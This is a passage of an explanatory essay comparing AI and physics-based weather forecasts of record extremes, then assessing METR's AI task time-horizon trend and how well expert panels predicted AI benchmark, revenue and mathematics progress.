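HRES caught the most heat records, but it also forecast one and a half times as many as occurred, and nearly two thirds of its warnings were false. The earlier study scored the models only on occasions when a record had occurred, so the 99 false alarms did not lower HRES's score. Such a test favors whichever forecaster predicts disasters most often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

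Changing the penalty can reverse the ranking. Suppose the old record is 38°C. One model forecasts 37° and the day reaches 39°, which is a miss. Another forecasts 39° and the day reaches 37°, which is a false alarm. Under squared error on record days only, the penalty is 4 for the miss and 0 for the false alarm. Biegert and colleagues also tried a score based only on temperatures above the old record, which gives a penalty of 1 for the miss and 3 for the false alarm. HRES usually beat the learned models under the first score, but at longer ranges all of them beat it under the second. Neither score is obviously right. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply, for example, would prefer false alarms to misses.

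When the researchers corrected each model's biases before scoring, the models held roughly the same amount of information about extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that the learned models had more potential in most cases after such a correction.

All of these tests compare single forecasts. A learned model trained on squared error predicts an average of possible futures, which is bound to be less extreme than the individual futures HRES simulates. Wessel and colleagues avoided this mismatch by comparing whole ensembles on record heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble, and the operational GenCast's was 21% lower. Records happened 48% more often than ECMWF's raw ensemble predicted, while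 the actual number was within about 3% of WeatherNext 2's prediction.

Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 of ECMWF's runs, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. Like the earlier study, these percentages count only occasions when a record was broken, which is a weakness. The Brier scores also include occasions when no record was broken, and they also favor WeatherNext 2.

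But the result depends on what counts as a record. Wessel and colleagues used two standard reconstructions of the weather of 2022. One contained 795,818 record-breaking cases and the other 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The learned models did clearly better on the first, which resembled the data that developers had used to tune them. Results on the second were mixed, and the physical ensemble sometimes did better. When the forecasts were tested against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models again did better, but by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead.

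This is enough to reject the claim that learned models cannot forecast record heat. They may be able to do so because a temperature that is unprecedented in one place is often ordinary in another. The Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events* attributes success on unprecedented events to learning from other regions. But the evidence covers only one year and one variable, and temperature is easier to forecast than most variables because it varies smoothly.

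Violent wind seems harder to forecast. In the comparison by Biegert and colleagues, all three learned models missed more than 90% of wind records, while HRES missed 62%. In a 2026 conference talk, Zhang and colleagues summarized other studies in which learned models were better at forecasting a cyclone's path but worse at forecasting its strength. The reanalysis understates the strongest cyclones, so a network that imitates it will understate them too.

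### What AI forecasters don't have

Numerical weather forecasting had unusual advantages. Bjerknes could write down the equations in 1904, half a century before any machine could solve them in time to forecast. Balloons, aircraft and satellites later filled the gaps in the observations that he had complained about. Forecasters also find out every day, at thousands of places, whether they were right. These tests are not independent, but there are enough of them to measure a one-percent improvement. With this feedback, the American unit of 1955 could discover that its forecasts were poor and correct them within five years.

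Learned models could forecast the weather without the equations only after physical models had turned decades of scattered observations into a complete record of the atmosphere, with a new entry every few hours. No one has a comparable record of AI research. AI forecasters have a few dozen leading models, a few years of benchmark results, and little information about what happens inside the companies that build the models.

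In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, an American policy research organization, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare weather forecasting with forecasting the arrival of general AI from trends in computing power. Weather forecasting has competing research groups, national agencies and decades of refinement. They consider general AI forecasting a young field with few independent models, closer to early climate projection or pandemic planning. Some inputs to these forecasts are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models or check them for coding errors. Most importantly, no one can check how well calibrated the forecasts are, because general AI has not arrived.

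Language models drafted most of the report's text, and the researchers directed and checked the drafting. The report reviews existing work rather than testing forecasts itself, and its judgement is an informed opinion. But the points behind that judgement are easy to verify, and the absence of outcomes is hard to dispute.

Sarma and colleagues raise another difficulty that meteorologists don't face, which is that a forecast can change what it predicts. A forecast of rapid AI progress can attract money and talent and so bring the progress forward. Their example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. Chip companies came to treat it as a schedule they had to keep, which helped it stay true.

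Forecasts of general AI have the fewest outcomes to check against. Narrower quantities, such as a model's score on a fixed set of tasks, become known within months, so forecasters can build a track record on them and learn how far to trust a fitted curve.

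## METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI completes

One of the most widely used fitted curves in AI forecasting comes from METR, a research non-profit. It tracks the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task that a system completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system works for two hours. METR found that the horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, and the simplest forecast extends that trend. Forecasting panels also predict the time horizon, and some simulations of AI progress use it as an input.

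### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a three-second task, the AI picks out the shell script from four file names. In a 56-minute task, it writes a Python script that converts data from one format to another. In an eight-hour task, it tries to make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster.

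METR hired professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it had no usable times, researchers estimated the length. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to its success rate:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success on a task of length t. The number h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t = h, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for p = 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

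80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A system with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and β = 0.86 has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and should complete about 23% of four-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap between the two horizons, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can be much more reliable on some of them than on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

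The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The fitted line shows the horizon doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same pace. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, which shifts the line without changing its slope much.

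METR has since revised the method twice. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks and raises the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). In March it corrected an error in the curve fitting and explained the correction in a research note (METR, 2026). The program had penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses the 50% mark at a longer task, so the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

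### When would the horizon reach a working month?

Kwa and colleagues extended their line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A similar calculation is easy to do with the newer figures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes in the January table. A working month is 10,020 minutes, so the number of doublings still to go was

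log₂(10,020/320) = 4.97

METR gives three doubling times, depending on which models go into the fit.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196.5 days | 976 days | July 2028 |
| From 2023 | 130.8 days | 650 days | September 2027 |
| From 2024 | 88.6 days | 440 days | February 2027 |

The choice of fitting window moves the date by almost 18 months. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5, from 170 to 729 minutes, matters less. At the middle doubling time, starting from 170 minutes would delay the date by four months and starting from 729 would bring it forward by five. The March correction would delay it by six weeks at most. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would add two or more doublings, or nine to eleven months.

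These dates come without probabilities. METR publishes an interval of 107 to 161 days for the middle doubling time, but it calculates this by resampling the tasks and the runs, so the interval measures how much the slope depends on METR's choice of tasks. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that the trend will change. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends METR's trend to the same working month but resamples the models instead. Its bands therefore leave out the uncertainty in the tasks, and also assume that the trend continues.

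In the first year of outcomes, horizons grew faster than the slow version of the trend predicted. On the newer tasks, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025. Doubling every 207 days, it would have grown to 5.4 hours by early February 2026. METR's corrected reading for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released around then, was 12 hours, more than double the forecast. Without the publicly available tasks, the reading was 7.2 hours, only a third above it. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that o3 was above the long-run line and had suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024.

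### How fast a trend forecast should lose confidence

Economists who study technology have a way to turn a trend into a probability forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, looked at the cost of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They treated the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock:

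y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and the shock n has mean zero and standard deviation K. The same algebra applies if y is the logarithm of a time horizon.

Suppose a forecaster has m yearly changes to learn from. Their average, μ̂, is the best estimate of the drift, and the forecast for τ years ahead adds τ × μ̂ to the latest value. The error has two parts:

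error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_τ)

The second part is the sum of the shocks still to come. Variances of independent shocks add up, so this contributes τK². The first part exists because the forecaster doesn't know the true drift. An average of m shocks has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the mistake by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two contributions add:

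variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks. It is intrinsic uncertainty, at least within this model, because it would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The term τ²/m comes from not knowing the drift, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. It is larger than the first term only when the forecast horizon is longer than the record.

No one has a good estimate of K, the yearly noise, for AI. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K for transistors and hard disks was about half the yearly drift. METR's long-run trend is nearly two doublings a year, so one doubling a year is a reasonable value of K to try. The table compares a six-year record (roughly the fit from 2019) with a two-year record (roughly the fit from 2024). Variances are in squared doublings.

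| Years ahead | Variance from future shocks | Variance from unknown drift, six-year record | Typical error, six-year record | Variance from unknown drift, two-year record | Typical error, two-year record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 doublings | 0.5 | 1.2 doublings |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 doublings | 4.5 | 2.7 doublings |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 3.5 doublings | 18 | 4.9 doublings |

An error of 2.1 doublings is more than a factor of four in either direction, or a little over a year of progress at the long-run pace. Under this model, measuring more systems within the same two years hardly improves the estimate of the drift. Averaging the yearly changes cancels the intermediate values, so the estimate depends only on the first and last values and the time between them.

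The formula favours the long window only because it assumes constant drift. If AI progress sped up in 2024, the older data bias the forecast, and the short window may be better despite its larger error.

METR's straight-line fit makes a more optimistic assumption than the random walk. It treats each model's distance from the line as temporary, so a good year doesn't help predict the level of the next, whereas in a random walk it raises the starting point for every later year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast technology costs more accurately, especially over short periods.

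Farmer and Lafond tested their method with hindcasts. For each technology, they started from each possible past year, fitted the drift to the previous five yearly changes, and forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with τ much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. This seems to be mainly because the shocks were not independent. Good years tended to follow good years, so shocks partly reinforced each other instead of cancelling. Once they allowed for this correlation, the formula matched the errors well at almost every value of τ. However, they chose the strength of the correlation to match those same errors, so the good fit is weaker evidence for the method than a successful prediction would have been.

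Farmer and Lafond applied the method to 33 yearly changes in the price of solar modules. They estimated a chance of about 5% that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, even though the price had been falling by 10% a year.

But the hindcasts probably make trend extrapolation look slightly more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop. Over the longest forecast horizons, progress also tended to be slower than predicted, although the evidence for this bias is weak.

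Applying these results to AI is also questionable. The fastest-improving technology in the set was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of 2.3 a year, while METR's horizon grew by a factor of 3.6 a year even on the slowest of the three fits. Faster technologies had noisier progress in Farmer and Lafond's data, so a forecaster who takes K from a slow technology will be overconfident.

A forecast based on causes may be only slightly better than one based on dates alone. Engineers have long known that costs fall as a factory makes more of something, so they can forecast costs from total production instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods on past technologies and found that forecasts from production were only slightly more accurate. When one forecast was far off, the other usually missed in the same direction by a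 similar amount.

### Exponential, faster or levelling off?

The random walk allows for noise around an exponential trend, but the trend might not be exponential. METR's main argument for an exponential trend is that, for models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted far better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects the logistic curve, which starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling, because it has seen no sign of slowing.

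The horizon's rise from seconds to hours in six years is good evidence against linear growth, which would have added the same number of minutes each year. It is much weaker evidence against a gentle acceleration or an eventual ceiling. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Moss fitted four curves to the newer data and found that all fitted equally well but gave different forecasts. For when the horizon would reach 125 years of human work, the exponential curve gave a 95% interval from June 2031 to October 2033, while a curve with steadily accelerating growth gave July 2028 to March 2032.

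It isn't hard to see why the data are so unhelpful about a ceiling. Write the logistic curve as

h = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k the early growth rate and t₀ the date when the horizon reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀ this is almost the same as the exponential L × e^(k(t − t₀)). A little algebra shows that the logistic falls below that exponential by exactly the fraction h/L. Suppose the ceiling were 60 hours. Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, would be 9% below the exponential, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, would be 20% below. The uncertainty in each reading is about a factor of two either way.

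Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than that, because the models attempt the same tasks. But a shortfall of 20% is only about six weeks of progress at the middle doubling time, and a late release could cause that. The readings therefore can't rule out a ceiling a few times higher than the highest reading, though this doesn't make such a ceiling likely.

Acceleration is just as hard to establish. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the first takes 89 days, five doublings take 364 days instead of 445. Over a single year that is less than one extra doubling. But the doubling times form a shrinking series like the one in Lorenz's argument about storms:

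89 + 80.1 + 72.1 + … = 890 days

Any number of doublings would take less than two and a half years in total. An infinite horizon would mean only that AI succeeded at least 50% of the time on tasks of any length. This curve and the steady exponential give similar forecasts for next year but very different ones for 2029.

METR's three doubling times are shorter for more recent periods, but part of this apparent acceleration comes from the new tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old set of tasks and 131 days on the new set. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper without any change in the AI systems. The old tasks also showed a faster trend since 2024, with a doubling time of 109 days, so the acceleration is probably real, though METR gives no interval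 for the post-2024 doubling time on either set of tasks.

The shape of the curve depends on the scale. METR's chart gives the same height to an advance from 3 minutes to 30 as to one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but nobody has shown that the two advances are equally large. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this by using the results of 26 systems to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI, then comparing that difficulty with the time the task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. The advance from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the advance from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

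They checked their curves with proper scoring rules on groups of tasks held out from the fit, and their estimates beat the standard method on every measure. The improvement came mostly from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, their method and the simpler ones gave nearly the same estimates, so the recent trend holds. But they point out that the rate at which difficulty rises with task length could change again for tasks longer than any in the set. If difficulty rose more slowly between a day and a month, the horizon would jump without unusual progress in AI. If it rose faster, the horizon would stall while AI kept improving.

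Past measurements can't settle these disputes, so a forecaster also has to rely on other reasons. A forecaster might bend the trend upwards if they expect AI to speed up its own development, or downwards if they expect money or chips to run short. A trend forecast should give each shape some probability, which makes the distribution much wider than any of METR's intervals.

### What the tasks leave uncertain

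Even the current level of the horizon is uncertain. Thomas Kwa wrote in a 2026 METR note on the limits of the measure that he had no idea whether the true figure for one Claude model was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. METR's March note shows how much the estimate for Opus 4.6 depends on reasonable choices in the analysis.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12.0 hours |
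| Treating every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Leaving out the public tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Leaving out the public tasks and adjusting the task lengths | 5.3 hours |

The second row is odd because improving a model's results lowers its 50% horizon. The fitted curve puts a strong model's success rate near 100% on very short tasks. If the model occasionally fails one, the fit can only account for this by flattening the whole curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but almost doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

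The adjustment for task lengths corrects for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. When several people did the same task, 80% of their times were within a factor of three of the estimated true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses were within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks it lists as longest, for the same reason that the highest score on a noisy exam usually involves some luck. It estimates that correcting for this would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

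Removing the public tasks has such a large effect on Opus 4.6 because a handful of them, in machine learning research, account for almost five of the twelve hours in its horizon. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10% when METR removed the public tasks. On one of the machine learning tasks, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the improvement is genuine.

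METR's test suite has very few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) counted only 14 in the range that mattered most for models at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon substantially. A developer could get those successes by training on similar problems. Time Horizon 1.1 lowered the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

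In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described the chart as having ended with that model. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule of excluding any model with a horizon above 16 hours. The rule is a reasonable way to keep out bad measurements, but it also removes the models that advanced the most, so a line fitted to the rest can miss a recent acceleration.

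None of METR's tasks takes longer than 30 hours, so METR could not confirm a 167-hour horizon even if a model had one. The earliest date in the table above, February 2027, is four months away, and there may be no way to tell whether that forecast was right. Forecasters who want their predictions scored would do better to predict something the current tasks can measure, such as when a model will first reach an 80% horizon of eight hours.

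METR's human times come from professionals who had never seen the code before, which is rarely true of people doing their own jobs. On METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a newcomer eight hours might therefore take a maintainer half an hour to an hour and a half. AI systems did worse on messier tasks, such as those without clear feedback, than on less messy ones, though their performance improved at a similar rate on both.

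Other kinds of work have different horizons. METR found that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. That gap is five to seven doublings, or roughly two to two and a half years at the middle doubling time if both grow at the same pace. A forecast that AI will reach a one-month horizon on METR's tasks is therefore about well-specified software work that a program can grade, and much of a software engineer's job doesn't fit that description.

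### How much independent evidence is there?

The trend would be easier to trust if several groups had measured it independently. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 AI systems and 71 quantitative findings selected from the public evidence available on 12 August 2026. METR's measurements made up 52 of the findings, or 73%. The squared shares of all the sources sum to 0.542, so by this measure the evidence was as concentrated as if it came from 1.85 (1/0.542) equally large sources. A flaw in METR's tasks could affect all 52 results.

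Costa first tried to build a forecast that linked AI abilities to training compute. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a public estimate of their training compute and a METR horizon. Companies with closed models had mostly not disclosed their training compute, and estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon in Costa's data.

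Those figures describe Costa's selection, which he says isn't a census. The last one in particular overstates the gap, because Costa used only readings from Time Horizon 1.1. METR's log lists earlier measurements of several downloadable models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The selection probably also exaggerates METR's share, since he collected the data to link compute with METR's horizons. The missing compute figures are harder to attribute to his selection. A forecaster can't assume that the systems with published figures are typical, because companies choose what to disclose.

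Costa also compared seven systems that METR had measured with both the old and new tasks. One doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A forecaster who combines old and new measurements without adjusting for this will see some acceleration that comes from the change of scale. Seven systems are too few to estimate the adjustment well. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference between the scales would take about 31 systems measured on both, and METR re-measured only 14 models when it changed its tasks. If METR replaces its tasks again with ones long enough for the newest models, it will need to run many older models on them too, so that forecasters can separate changes in the rate of progress from the effect of the new scale.

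## What forecasting panels expected of AI, and what happened

One way to judge whether a trend like METR's will last is to combine the forecasts of many informed people. Several groups have done this since 2021, and enough of the outcomes are now known to check their forecasts. Most panels underestimated progress on benchmark scores, but the size of the error depended on who answered and often on the details of the question.

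### How panels state their forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a roughly monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, which collected answers from 339 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters, and 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

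For a yes-or-no question, panelists give a probability. For a quantity, they usually give three values, which they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. FRI then reports the panel's median for each value. In 2025, the experts' median forecasts for the share of American work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030 were 9%, 18% and 28%.

That range leaves out the disagreement between experts. To include it, Murphy and colleagues fit a distribution to each person's answers and average these into a single pooled distribution. Its variance has two parts:

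total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

For work hours in 2030, the pooled distribution had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The experts' own uncertainty made up 53% of the variance, and disagreement between them made up the rest. A typical expert's forecast therefore had a standard deviation of about 16 points, and the experts' central estimates had one of about 15. Across all such questions, uncertainty and disagreement contributed almost equally to the variance. Averaging several well-calibrated forecasts usually produces a distribution that is too wide.

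Questions about AGI need a definition and often a condition. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

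Someone who held all of these median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and would not reach 50% until about 2057, so it would be a misquotation to summarize them as "experts expect AGI by 2050".

On another LEAP question, experts gave an average of 23% to a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, but they were asked what percentage of panelists would choose that scenario as the best match. A critic of *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement of the panel, pointed out that with this wording the answers may not be probabilities. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 25%.

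Conditional forecasts can also estimate what a test result would lead to. In a pilot with FRI, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up if AI systems reached various results on tests of AI research ability.

### The first scored forecasts

In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt helped commission a contest in which competitive forecasters predicted scores on four benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic and professional subjects. A year later, models had beaten the forecasts on both. The contest's forecasts were too low again in the second year. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did better, and so did Steinhardt, who made his own forecasts after seeing the first year's errors.

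Forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also underestimated progress on benchmarks, according to an analysis from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. But they overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a much larger tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

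| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad result was the largest surprise. In 2022 the experts expected it to come in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

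Over all the resolved questions, however, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group's typical member beat two simple rules: predicting no change and continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The choice of questions favored the simple rules somewhat, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

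### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

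| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters' record is good, and their errors went in both directions. Some had better information than the starting scores suggest, because OpenAI's o3 had just raised the FrontierMath record to 24% and the SWE-bench record to 71.7%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained the shortfall on SWE-bench. But in February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's hardest problems and found that at least 59% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those faulty problems make up about 16%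 of the whole benchmark, so a forecast of 88% may have been close to the highest score a model could legitimately reach.

LEAP's panelists did worse on FrontierMath, although they answered months later. The median expert predicted a score of 75% by the end of 2030. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who is on the panel, predicted 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

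In June 2026 Epoch AI, which maintains FrontierMath, released a version that corrected errors in 42% of the problems. The corrections probably made scores above 90% easier to reach, but the forecasts were still too low, since scores on the old version had already passed Todd's figure a year early.

Todd compares his forecasts with those of superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and the public, and concludes that nearly all of them predicted slower progress than occurred. His overall case is strong, but some of his examples are weaker than they look.

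Todd writes that most people expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026 and that it did so in April. FRI's median forecasts from the spring 2026 round were 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview and published the result on 8 May. Progress was faster than the panel expected, since almost eight months of the year remained, but the result exceeded only the public's median.

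In a late 2025 survey, the median expert forecast AI scores of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, apparently five years early. But the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and the best earlier models had solved one each. If the 15 are a random sample of similar problems, GPT-5.2's true success rate could be anywhere from 12% to 62%.

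The benchmark's problems also change over time, and the forecast resolves to the highest score on any version. When many models take small tests, the highest score will partly reflect luck. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, which on a 15-problem set would be eight correct answers instead of five. The forecast was clearly too low, but "five years early" is too precise a measure of the error.

The weakest example is the share of work that AI assists. Todd reports that most panelists expected 4% by the end of 2025 and that the actual figure was 5.7%. But FRI had shown them a starting value of 2%, taken from an early draft of an economics paper. A later draft gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panelists who forecast 4% expected the share to double, but it grew by only about 40% from the revised midpoint. Their forecasts were too low because the starting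 value was too low, and if anything they overestimated the growth.

Forecasters more clearly underestimated revenue. The AI Digest group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting value explains part of this miss too, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct value, forecasters who assumed revenue would triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Superforecasters later predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of 2026, while Todd puts the total at $100 billion by July.

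The largest forecasting miss may turn out to be in mathematics. LEAP's median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2030. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians have solved only one. Todd gave AI a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Confirming it could take years, so it is too early to score these forecasts.

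### How wording moves the researchers' dates

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when they expect AI to reach various milestones. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that they gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and the same chance that all occupations would become fully automatable by 2116.

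The forecast date for machines being able to take over every occupation is 69 years later than the date for machines doing every task better than people, although the second ability seems to imply the first. In the previous survey, from 2022, the dates were 2164 for occupations and 2060 for tasks. The date for tasks moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. That shift is much smaller than the difference made by changing the question's wording from tasks to occupations. AI Impacts notes that the two questions have always produced very different answers.

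The forecast dates also depend on how researchers combine the answers. Each participant gives three pairs of a year and a probability. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that an analyst must fit a curve through each person's three points and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. Suppose three people give an event a 90%, 30% and 15% chance of happening by 2050. The average is 45% and the median is 30%, so two analysts could publish quite different dates from the same answers.

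No one can score the long-range dates yet, but the surveys also cover nearer milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* rates the 352 researchers' predictions for the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey "just right" overall. The predictions in the 2022 survey were less accurate, as within months ChatGPT and GPT-4 had reached milestones, such as writing a high school history essay, that researchers had expected to take years.

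Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers. Their median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

### Forecasts that were too fast, and forecasts that were right

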